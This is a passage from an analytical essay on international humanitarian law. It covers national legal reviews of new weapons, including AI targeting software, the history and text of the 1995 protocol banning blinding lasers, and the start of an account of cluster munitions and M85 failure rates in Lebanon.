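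A state that makes its own weapons should review them at the design stage, again as it develops and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract, even if it only plans to export them. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on assurances from the manufacturer or another government. If a private company develops a weapon for the open market, Buchan thinks the duty to review arises once the state examines the weapon, for example when the company applies for an export licence. An old weapon counts as new for a state acquiring it for the first time. A state should review a weapon again if a modification changes its function or if the state takes on a new treaty commitment.

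The reviewer first looks for a specific ban or limit. The ICRC lists treaties from the 1868 declaration on explosive projectiles to the CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war, along with customary bans such as the one on poison. Only rules that bind the reviewing state count. For example, a party to the 1997 mines treaty must reject an anti-personnel mine at this point, while a state that never joined goes on to check any limits it has accepted under the CCW.

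If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules, including those on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons and severe environmental damage. Under the ICRC's guide, this part of the review needs evidence of the weapon's failure rate, the area it affects, the size of the wounds it causes, the expected death rate, and whether a reasonably equipped hospital could treat the injuries. Commanders normally judge proportionality for each attack, but a reviewer can warn them that a weapon with a very wide blast will be hard to use lawfully in a town. The reviewer considers only normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

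The ICRC adds the Martens Clause as a final test for a weapon that no existing rule covers. Buchan rejects this step because he, like some other lawyers, uses the clause only to interpret other rules.

A reviewer who finds that every normal use would be unlawful should reject the weapon, and the ICRC considers that the state must then stop developing or buying it. More often, the reviewer has to decide which uses to allow. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it for only the first set of conditions, and the army can write that limit into its rules of engagement. The reviewer can also require design changes before approving it.

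### Weapons and the equipment that supports them

Before any of this happens, somebody must decide that the item needs a review. That decision is easy for a rifle and much harder for software.

The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limits a weapon system to components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property", including munitions. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a somewhat broader view and would examine a targeting sensor as part of the missile system it belongs to. Buchan applies a similar test to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system that identifies incoming projectiles, predicts where they will land and launches interceptors. He treats the whole system as a weapon because these steps form one uninterrupted chain.

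The wider view treats "means" as a separate category from weapons. In 2003 Justin McClelland, a British officer who carried out weapons reviews, defined means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force", such as a mine-clearing vehicle. The narrow view has some precedent, since lawyers had often read "means and methods" as a single phrase about weapons, with "means" referring to their design and "methods" to their use. But the treaty lists weapons and means separately, which favours McClelland's reading. His definition still leaves the limits of the category unclear, because fuel trucks and field kitchens also help an army to attack.

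Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute, proposed four criteria in a 2022 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. She would replace the usual talk of "weapons review" with a review of "technologies of warfare", and would ask:

1. whether the item or its expected use could violate international law;
2. whether it will be integral to important military decisions, such as the choice of targets;
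3. whether it interprets or filters information that people then act on, instead of only displaying it;
4. whether the military intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

A drone's video feed does not meet the third criterion, but facial recognition software that compares the video with a database of suspects does. The criteria would keep most office and supply software out of the review. However, the first criterion is an awkward filter because somebody has to do part of the legal review to find out whether there is a legal risk.

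Goussac and Liivoja worry that arguments over these definitions may make reviews less useful. They favour an approach developed by the Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland, in which the reviewer lists what a system does, asks which of those functions international law regulates, and checks whether the system can comply. This lets a government that wants to review widely do so without deciding whether its software is a "means", though one that wants to avoid a review can still argue that its software falls outside the definition.

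### Software that recommends targets

Suppose an army buys software that combines phone records, drone video and informants' reports to list people who probably belong to an enemy armed group. Analysts check each name and a senior officer approves it. An air force unit, rather than the software, then fires a missile that passed its review years ago.

Under the narrow view, the army does not have to review the software, because it injures nobody directly and the human decisions between the software and the missile make it hard to call the two a single weapon system. The officer must still verify each target and weigh the expected civilian harm, but no lawyer has to examine the software's error rate before the army starts using it. This gives developers an incentive to add a human approval step to an automatic system, since the software may then fall outside the review even if the approval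 is a formality.

Under the wider view, the software is a means of warfare because it directly affects whom the army attacks. It also meets Klonowska's criteria. The reviewer would therefore ask for test data. If one name in ten is wrong, a list of 500 includes about 50 people who do not belong to the group, and the reviewer must check whether the analysts have enough time and information to find them. People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation. The reviewer might require a second, independent source for every name, or reject the software if the analysts cannot catch enough of its mistakes.

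Israel has used systems of this kind in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Buchan describes Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets, Gospel, which does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Humans make the final decisions, but he classes all three as means of warfare because they help to identify or locate targets. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship to navigate would not qualify. For Where's Daddy?, he thinks the reviewer should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require them to estimate that harm carefully before each strike. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were nearby or using a less destructive munition.

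A lawyer who thinks that "means" covers only weapons could still bring such software into a review by treating the selection of targets by algorithm as a new method of warfare. This would not work in the United States, where the review policy does not cover methods.

### What reviews of cyber tools teach about AI

Several states already review their cyber tools, so military lawyers have some experience of reviewing software. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), apply that experience to AI. Tools capable of causing harm or destruction need a review, but tools intended only for use below the level of armed conflict do not. Commercial civilian software needs one when a military acquires it for use in conflict. There is disagreement over how much harm makes a cyber operation an "attack", and Jevglevskaja points out that a narrow definition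 would exempt some very damaging tools from review.

Some of the legal tests also carry over. A program that targets everyone who visits a website, whether soldier or civilian, is indiscriminate, and it would still be indiscriminate if an AI system directed it. A program that does damage after the victim performs some harmless action could count as a booby-trap, and would then be subject to the existing restrictions on booby-traps.

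Cyber units often build a tool for one operation and may have to modify it during the fighting, which leaves little time for a ministry committee to meet. Germany therefore combines its legal reviews of cyber tools with the planning of operations. Vestner and Borgesano think this model could be useful for AI. Buchan is more cautious about reviews in the field, because a commander's legal adviser may not understand a complex AI system or be able to reach the engineers who do. The German model probably works best as an addition to an earlier, slower review that can establish how the system behaves before anyone plans an attack with it.

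### Systems that change after approval

A single review is usually enough for an artillery shell, because shells made next year will behave like the ones the reviewer examined. But software changes with every update, and a system that keeps learning in the field can change without anyone deciding to modify it.

Vestner and Borgesano suggest borrowing the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Under that test, "significant changes" to a tool require a new review, but minor changes that do not alter its operational effects do not. Buchan applies much the same test to AI. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, but modifying a defensive program so that it pursues attackers into their own networks does. He concludes that AI systems do not need continuous review while in service.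 Australia's guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons into their use by the armed forces.

Many updates will be harder to classify than Buchan's examples. Suppose a program recognises armoured vehicles reliably in the desert, and the supplier retrains it on images of cities. The sensors, the weapon and the operating instructions stay the same. The program may now do better in cities and worse in the desert, and a description of the update will not show whether the change is significant. To find out, the army has to repeat the tests, which are much of the work of a new review.

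Tests also reveal less about a neural network than about a shell. Developers often cannot explain why a network produces a particular output, so a system that tests well may not perform as well in unfamiliar surroundings. Vestner and Borgesano argue that states must be more diligent with systems that learn. Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. An army could also switch off learning in the field and test each new version before issuing it, but it would then adapt more slowly than its enemy.

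The supplier may also make the review harder. Goussac and Liivoja compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the product keeps changing after the sale. The company may hold most of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent the reviewer from seeing it.

### States as judges of their own weapons

Few states are known to review weapons. In 2006 only nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national procedure. The ICRC (2016) later put the number known to conduct reviews at 15 to 20. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty, but she included states, such as Russia and Italy, that had only told other governments that they complied. Her total also includes Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the Protocol. Without them, the total is about eighteen of the 174 parties at the time, or roughly one in ten. Others may hold reviews without saying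 so, or rely on other states' reviews, though the ICRC says a state buying a weapon may not do this.

Governments usually keep the findings of their reviews confidential, and the ICRC accepts that they have no duty to publish them. They must still tell other parties about their review procedures. In 2017 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published a compendium describing how nine states conduct reviews. Denmark made its regulation public in 2018.

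The ICRC has been planning to update its own guide for about ten years. The UK government (2016) expected work on the update that year, and The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that a new version was forthcoming. The ICRC does not appear to have published one by December 2026, and Buchan still relies on the 2006 text.

Critics object that this system lets governments judge their own weapons in secret. A ministry that has spent years developing a weapon has a motive to interpret a vague rule generously, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Article 36, a campaign group named after the provision, also considers national reviews too narrow for autonomous weapons, which it says raise ethical and political questions about human control that states should settle together. Some delegations at CCW meetings have said that reviews are of limited value without common international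 standards.

Defenders reply that a state can keep its findings secret but disclose its methods, including who carries out the review, at what stage, and whether a negative finding stops the purchase. Fourteen states discussed their procedures at a forum in 2015, and government experts did so again in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Thorough reviews are also in states' own interest, since they can save states from paying for weapons they cannot lawfully use and protect their soldiers from prosecution. Goussac and Liivoja add that any future international rules on military AI will depend on national reviews to put them into practice, especially while states have no agreed way to verify one another's systems.

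This is a good argument for holding reviews, but most of it assumes a government that wants to obey the law. If an army approved the resin grenade, outsiders could not tell from its published procedure whether the reviewer had taken the surgeons' objection seriously, or whether the army had reviewed its targeting software at all.

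## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were used in war?

On 29 September 1988, the US Army's chief lawyer signed a legal opinion concluding that a soldier could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy for life. Most legal opinions on new weapons do not become public, but this one did. On 13 October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, the United States and 43 other states adopted a CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently.

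The Vienna ban succeeded largely because armies gave up little by accepting it. Blinding lasers had doubtful military value, and the protocol did not restrict the lasers that armies already relied on. The one government that had openly opposed a protocol also changed its policy three weeks before the conference opened.

### From science fiction to a sales leaflet

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs. These beams are dangerous to the eye because its lens focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina. This raises the energy per unit of area about 100,000 times, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy part of the retina.

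Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 but found few supporters, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments also vote, to note that existing law might already prohibit blinding people with lasers. A few states that were interested in such weapons resisted. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who worked for the ban, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most other states thought the weapons were science fiction. Her article is the most detailed account of how the ban came about.

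The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Participants at the first discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers. Laser and eye specialists studied the technical and medical effects at the second, and doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries at the third. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but the great majority wanted a new CCW protocol. Their governments were less interested. Many officials also told the ICRC they doubted that the law set any limits on what soldiers could do to one another in battle.

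The campaign for a ban got its chance in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. France mainly wanted states to tighten the protocol on landmines, but Sweden pressed hard for an agenda that also allowed new protocols. By January 1995 twenty-five states had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States had opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the trouble a protocol would cause for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

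By then, lasers that could blind people already existed. American companies had worked on them since the mid-1970s, and the US Army had sent prototypes to the Gulf War of 1991 but had not used them. Its most advanced portable model, the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could also blind people up to a kilometre away. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair. According to the leaflet, one of its main uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May the campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American programmes and judged that all of them could be used to blind people. Doswald-Beck thinks this news helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer treat the problem as distant.

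### Did the old rule already forbid blinding?

No treaty mentioned lasers, so using them to blind soldiers was illegal only if it broke the rule against unnecessary suffering. The Army memorandum of 1988, which the ICRC has republished as *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), began by noting the oddity that a soldier may kill an enemy outright but may not use a weapon calculated to make him suffer needlessly. W. Hays Parks, who drafted the memorandum, reasoned that a law which permits killing cannot require every wound to heal by the end of the war. Shell fragments, mines and flying debris had blinded American soldiers in both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. Because these often killed people as well, he considered an injury from a laser "more humane".

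Parks also thought that a ban would be inconsistent. A crew that aims a laser rangefinder at an enemy tank may lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, so he saw no reason why blinding a soldier ten metres away should be a crime. He claimed that the law of war contained no comparable case, but it does. An attacker who bombs a bridge may lawfully cause some civilian deaths but may not aim at the civilians. Carnahan (1996), who had approved the memorandum on the Air Force's behalf, shows an even closer parallel in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, though he does not mean to criticise Parks. Fighter pilots may fire explosive bullets at aircraft and hit the crew, but the old ban on using them against soldiers on land still applies.

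The memorandum also cited Sweden's failed proposals as proof that blinding lasers were legal, since a new rule would be unnecessary if they were already banned. But governments often write treaties to settle what existing law means, and Sweden's proposals had failed partly because most delegates had never heard of the weapons.

The ICRC declared in a campaign brochure of May 1995 that existing law already prohibited "blinding as a method of warfare". Carnahan notes that the organisation had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law. The reasoning was that laser blindness is permanent and surgery cannot repair it, so it disables a soldier for life when the military purpose is only to remove him from the war. Experts at the ICRC's meetings estimated that sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation.

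American delegates repeatedly argued that it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. In *Blinding Laser Weapons*, Peters (1996), who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, objected that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. She also cited an estimate that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. By these figures, if ordinary weapons hit 100 soldiers, about 25 would die and some 37 of the 75 survivors would soon return to duty. If lasers blinded all 100 instead, 25 more would survive, but the 37 who would have recovered would be blind for life, along with the rest. Some of those 25 might still be killed, since a blinded soldier is an easy target for ordinary gunfire.

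Under the unnecessary suffering rule, an injury must gain a military advantage that justifies it. Whether a laser meets this test depends on what the army uses it for, so Carnahan considered three kinds of weapon separately.

The first was a laser that defends ships or troops against aircraft. In an American simulation, the attackers lost every aircraft on their first run against a position defended by lasers, and two out of ten after they changed tactics. Carnahan judged this advantage large enough to justify permanent eye injuries, since air defence has always killed pilots. He reached the same conclusion about portable lasers aimed at optical sights. These could help stop a tank, or a sniper, who can keep shooting with an injured leg but not with an injured sighting eye.

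Carnahan was much less sure about a laser rifle designed to blind the naked eye. Military experts had told the ICRC that it would be hard to hit the eyes of a running soldier, that the beam would not affect one running away, and that troops would need batteries as well as ammunition. He compared the rifle to the expanding bullets banned in 1899, which also caused terrible wounds for little military gain, and accepted that there was "a good argument" that it would break the old rule. He did not accept the ICRC's warning that eye injuries might come to make up 25 to 50 per cent of all casualties. Of 12,958 war-wounded Afghan refugees the ICRC had treated, only 23 per cent had bullet wounds, and he doubted that aimed lasers would injure more people than aimed rifles.

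Carnahan's distinction is more useful than either side's general claim. Existing law probably already prohibited a weapon built only to blind, and even a lawyer who had approved the 1988 memorandum came close to saying so. The law was far less clear on lasers that blinded people while also serving another military purpose, and states needed a new agreement to cover those.

### A change of policy in Washington

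In 1987 US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned the possible Soviet development of blinding lasers, but a year later the US Army's lawyers found such weapons lawful. Some American commanders also had doubts about them. When US troops took three experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, General Anthony Zinni would not let them use the lasers even to dazzle people.

President Clinton told members of Congress in February 1995 that a laser protocol would distract negotiators from landmines. After the Human Rights Watch report, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry asking for a ban on deliberate blinding, and Pentagon officials argued about it all summer. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 working LCMS units and 25 training models. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed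 to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to prohibit them. His deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding, "whether legal or not", and that the military had no identifiable need for it. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the LCMS programme.

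The Vienna conference gave lasers only four half-day sessions, because mines were its main business. China's support for a protocol was uncertain beforehand, but its delegate said on the second day that he was ready to negotiate. On 3 October a few of the states most concerned worked out the disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only version they could accept. Fifteen states complained that they had wanted something stricter. The talks on mines ended in deadlock, so the laser protocol was the session's only success.

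### What the Protocol prohibits

Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the fourth protocol to the CCW, bans the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is "their sole combat function" or only "one of their combat functions". The ban protects only "unenhanced vision".

The American delegation had proposed the words "specifically designed", following Perry's announcement. When others asked what the phrase meant, the Americans said it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, while the French understood it to mean "exclusively". The ICRC's delegate persuaded them to write the American explanation into the article, which avoided the "sole object" loophole of the 1899 gas declaration. The test still depends on design, so Article 1 does not cover a laser that can blind people but was not specifically designed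 to.

"Unenhanced vision" means vision with the naked eye or with glasses or contact lenses. It excludes vision through binoculars or a telescopic sight, which gather more of the beam and make the injury worse.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer these weapons to any state or non-state group. Austria proposed this, pointing out that a party could otherwise sell the weapons to a country that had not accepted the ban. Peters calls it the first ban on both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four states objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. A party may therefore develop, make and stockpile the weapons.

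Article 2 applies to all military laser systems and requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid causing permanent blindness. An earlier draft prohibited using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that this would expose soldiers to war crimes charges if a rangefinder accidentally blinded someone. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers being blinded than about their being accused of crimes, but it did not win the argument.

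Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added the words about optical equipment late in the talks, apparently to win over states that had resisted Article 2.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as incurable and seriously disabling loss of vision, and it counts the loss as seriously disabling if visual acuity using both eyes is below 20/200. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what a normally sighted person sees at 200 feet. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, told delegates that this was the wrong measure. Acuity tests measure blur, which suits diseases such as cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had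 broken the rule. Under the adopted definition, a soldier is not permanently blind if he loses one eye but sees well with the other, or if he loses his peripheral vision but keeps sharp central vision.

### Applying the text to real devices

An ordinary rangefinder does not fall under Article 1, because it is not designed to blind. If its beam blinds an enemy who happens to be near the target, Article 3 excuses the injury, provided the army has trained its crews and taken other feasible precautions. One precaution is to buy rangefinders that use eye-safe wavelengths, which some states had begun to do by 1995. It is less clear whether the Protocol covers a gunner who deliberately points a rangefinder at an enemy soldier's face. Doswald-Beck concludes that the Protocol bans all deliberate blinding, and several delegations stated the same view in Vienna. But the articles do not say so directly,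 and Bulgaria's proposal to forbid using any laser device as a blinding weapon was not adopted. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on the unnecessary suffering rule, which would reopen the argument the Protocol was supposed to settle.

A dazzler is a laser that temporarily blinds a person by flooding the eye with light. Troops use dazzlers to warn drivers approaching a checkpoint or to stop someone from aiming a gun. The Protocol permits weapons that cause only temporary blindness, but a dazzler's effect depends on distance. Suppose one is safe beyond 60 metres but can burn the retina at 20. Its makers designed it to dazzle, so Article 1 does not apply, even though a soldier who fires it at a driver 20 metres away may blind him permanently. Article 2 then requires the army to reduce that risk, for example with a sensor that cuts the power when someone is too close. In *HRW Questions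 US Laser Programs* (1998), Human Rights Watch warned that some dazzlers might be blinding weapons "in disguise" and that the distinction between the two was still unclear. If a dazzler is far more powerful than it needs to be at its normal range, a reviewer could treat that as evidence that its makers also meant it to blind.

Norinco's device is the easiest to classify because the company's leaflet advertised it for injuring eyes. Its other use, damaging optical sensors, would not exempt it from the ban. But another company could sell the same machine and describe it only as a defence against sensors.

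The LCMS was officially described as a weapon against optical devices, which Article 3 mentions by name. An electronic sensor shows its user a picture on a screen, so a laser can burn out the sensor without reaching anyone's eye. But a beam aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without damaging it and blinds the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that such an injury is the direct result of the attack and so cannot be "incidental". That is the better reading of the word, but it makes the reference to optical equipment cover less than some of the states that wanted it probably intended. Carnahan warned against applying the Protocol's "spirit" instead of the ordinary meaning of its terms.

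Within three weeks of the conference, Parks had written a new Army memorandum suggesting that states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier, though Article 1 does not mention numbers. Two members of Congress complained that this reading would make the Protocol meaningless, and in May 1996 Perry rejected it. He added that his department did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use. A reader still insisted in *Don't hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a letter to Military & Aerospace Electronics, that the 1988 legal opinion's conclusion "remains the position of the United States". That claim is compatible with Perry's decision, since a state can accept a treaty ban on a weapon without conceding that the weapon was illegal before.

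### Why the campaign succeeded

Horror at the injury certainly helped, but it only partly explains the ban. In 1994 the ICRC sent out a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918... Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The picture gave people a familiar image for a weapon that had not yet injured anyone in battle. But blindness was just as frightening in 1973 and 1986, when Sweden's proposals failed.

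Low military value is a stronger explanation. Peters cites an estimate that the United States had spent over $400 million on research and testing by 1995 without fully fielding a single system. Yet the Army planned to buy about 2,500 LCMS units, so some officers evidently expected lasers to be useful. They wanted them mainly for use against optical equipment, which the Protocol exempts. It bans only the weapon that Carnahan and the military experts thought least useful. The ban's narrow scope was therefore connected to the weapon's low value, because negotiators banned only what the major armies were willing to give up.

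Because the Protocol was negotiated by consensus, the United States could have blocked it alone in January 1995, so the American change of policy was essential. By October, the US policy statement had supplied much of Article 1. Pressure from Congress and publicity about the ten programmes were among the causes of the reversal. The change was also easy to make, since Perry and his senior commanders found no military need for the weapons to weigh against the discomfort about them.

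The timing of the conference also mattered. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser, so delegates could no longer call the danger imaginary, but no army had yet built its tactics around one. American officers could also picture their own troops as victims, because the US Marine Corps had warned that marines using binoculars risked permanent blindness from enemy lasers.

Human Rights Watch, which now cites the Protocol as a precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, also points to the fear that blinding lasers would spread and to the protection the text gave to legitimate lasers. Armies depended on laser rangefinders and target markers, which the negotiators could distinguish from a blinding rifle by their purpose. If the same laser had been essential for both targeting and blinding, Britain and the United States would have had a much stronger reason to reject the ban.

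### The record since 1998

The Protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counted 110 parties in July 2024, including China, Russia, Britain and, since 2009, the United States. The ICRC's study of customary law concluded in 2005 that the ban also binds states that have not joined. No government has admitted using a weapon designed to blind people permanently, and no army is known to have issued one widely.

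Drollette (2014) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that research on other laser weapons continued under different names, because the treaty had banned blinding lasers but not the research. American troops in Iraq used green laser dazzlers at checkpoints from 2006, hoping to stop drivers without shooting them. That August, The Army Lawyer (2006), a US military law journal, published "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons" by Richard Jackson and Jason Hutchinson.

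Most of the public disputes have involved ships and aircraft of countries at peace with each other:

- In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers at American aircraft near Djibouti and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it.
- In February 2022 Australia accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at one of its patrol aircraft.
- In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew. China said its crew had used a hand-held device to measure speed and distance.
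- In July 2025 Germany said that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied.
- In November 2025 Britain said that a Russian ship had directed lasers at British pilots.

These incidents are weak evidence of whether states obey Protocol IV. Nobody showed that the lasers were designed to blind permanently, and the CCW applies to armed conflicts, which these encounters were not. Other agreements fit these incidents better. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to use lasers against each other in peacetime in ways that might harm personnel. A code of conduct that China and other Pacific navies accepted in 2014 also discourages such use, but it is not legally binding.

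Armies have found a far more valuable use for powerful lasers than blinding soldiers. In May 2025 Israel announced that its forces had used lasers to shoot down drones during the war with Hezbollah. Article 1 does not cover these lasers because they are not designed to blind, though their operators must still consider whether stray or reflected light could injure someone's eyes. The ban has not been seriously tested, because it does not prohibit this more valuable use and no army has found that permanently blinding enemy soldiers gives it a real advantage.

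### Do early bans work?

Doswald-Beck called Protocol IV the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used on the battlefield. But the gas declaration of 1899 also came before the shells it prohibited. The same Hague conference adopted another early rule, on bombing from the air, and its history is much less encouraging.

In 1899 delegates agreed to ban the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years. They objected that balloons could not bomb accurately, and they limited the ban because they expected steerable balloons to be more accurate. Britain refused to ratify it. By 1907 Britain had begun to worry that aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy and supported renewing the ban, but France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted one. The renewal never gained general support. States did extend the rule against bombarding undefended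 towns to attack "by whatever means", which included aircraft.

Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Jurists drafted detailed rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. States did not adopt a general treaty on bombing targets on land until Additional Protocol I in 1977.

Sceptics conclude that states will ban a weapon early only if they expect it to be useless, and will abandon the ban if the weapon turns out to work. The balloon declaration fits this view well, but Britain's change of mind complicates it, because a government may also support banning a weapon that it expects to be very useful to its rivals.

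Defenders of early rules answer that even a failed rule can help later negotiators. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France justified the raid by claiming that they made poison gas, which suggests that it still felt some need to explain itself. The 1923 rules were never adopted, but the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in a 1963 case about the atomic bombs. The link is clearer for bullets, since the 1899 ban on expanding bullets expressly drew on the 1868 declaration. Campaigners against blinding lasers later used the memory of gas in much the same way.

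This argument is persuasive where a later text is openly based on an earlier one. But if every failure counts as preparation for some future success, no evidence could show that an early ban was a mistake. The rules on air warfare did very little to protect people in the cities bombed between 1914 and 1945, and states might have written the 1977 rules anyway after seeing the effects of that bombing.

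Renic, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that the best opportunity to ban a weapon comes when a battle-ready version seems imminent. Before that, officials find the danger hard to take seriously, and afterwards an army has equipment and tactics that it wants to keep. The laser campaign fits this pattern, though the opportunity was brief. Norinco showed its leaflet in the spring of 1995, and by the end of August the US Army had signed its first production contract.

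## How did cluster munitions become a prohibited category?

Cluster munitions were harder to ban than blinding lasers because armies had already used millions of them over four decades. In May 2008, 107 states meeting in Dublin adopted a treaty that bans nearly every type. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the negotiations and have not joined it.

### How the weapon works

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket, missile or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes an Israeli bomblet of that name. It was written by a former British bomb-disposal officer, a Norwegian defence scientist and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

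An M396 artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets. The gun crew sets a fuze to fire 400 to 600 metres above the ground, where a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back of the shell. The shell's spin flings most of them outwards, so they land in a rough ring up to 100 metres from the centre. When one of these 292-gram bomblets explodes, its copper cone becomes a jet that can pierce ten centimetres of steel, and its casing breaks into fragments that can kill within 10 to 12 metres. Gunners can therefore attack vehicles and soldiers across three hectares without knowing exactly where any of them are.

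The same spread endangers civilians. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six American M26 rockets releases 3,864 submunitions over a one-kilometre radius. Some do not explode, and these duds can kill people for decades. A child can easily pick one up, and rough handling can complete an arming sequence that stopped halfway. In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden.

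### Forty years under the general rules

Between 1964 and 1973 American aircraft dropped more than 270 million submunitions on Laos. Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster warheads in 1974, but neither the 1977 Protocols nor the CCW's protocols on particular weapons restrict cluster munitions by name. Military lawyers argued that cluster munitions did not count as indiscriminate weapons under the ordinary test, since a pilot can aim a cluster bomb at a column of tanks in a desert.

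Courts could still punish particular attacks. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić, in part for firing rockets with cluster warheads at Zagreb in 1995. The judges found that this rocket, fired from that distance, could not hit specific targets in a city, but they did not condemn cluster munitions in general.

The general rules worked less well for duds. A commander weighing civilian harm before an attack has to estimate how many bomblets will fail to explode, usually from test results. In 2003 British forces fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq, mostly around Basra, on the assumption that 0.74 per cent, or about 760, would fail. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who surveyed the area remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which implies a total of 4,000 to 8,000. His evidence is anecdotal, but if he was right, British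 officers could have applied the proportionality rule conscientiously and still underestimated the number of duds by a factor of five or more.

In 2003, CCW parties responded to the wider problem of unexploded munitions by adopting Protocol V, which requires states to clear them, or help clear them, after the fighting. The protocol does not limit the use of cluster munitions.

### The M85 in Lebanon

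During its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, Israel fired perhaps four million submunitions into southern Lebanon. The mine action centre there took this estimate from Israeli press reports and thought that a quarter of the submunitions had failed, leaving about a million duds. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* also reports an average failure rate of about 25 per cent for many of the types used.

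Most of these bomblets were old American designs, so governments that wanted to keep the weapon could blame the age of the stock. They pointed to the M85 as the modern alternative. It has a backup fuze, a burning delay that should set the bomblet off 15 seconds after it arms if it has not exploded on impact. Its makers and several armies put the failure rate below 1 per cent. Norwegian tests in 2006 produced 104 duds from 9,408 bomblets, or 1.1 per cent.

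King and colleagues then checked how the M85 had performed in combat. They identified 19 places in Lebanon where M85s had fallen and studied six of them in detail. Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers counted the empty shells and other parts at each site, multiplied the number of shells by the 49 bomblets each had carried, and compared the result with the number of duds found. They obtained firm figures for three sites. At one, no more than four shells had left at least 19 duds, a failure rate of at least 9.6 per cent. The other two had rates of 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. These rates exclude shells that failed to open properly; with those included, a quarter of the bomblets at the third site had failed.

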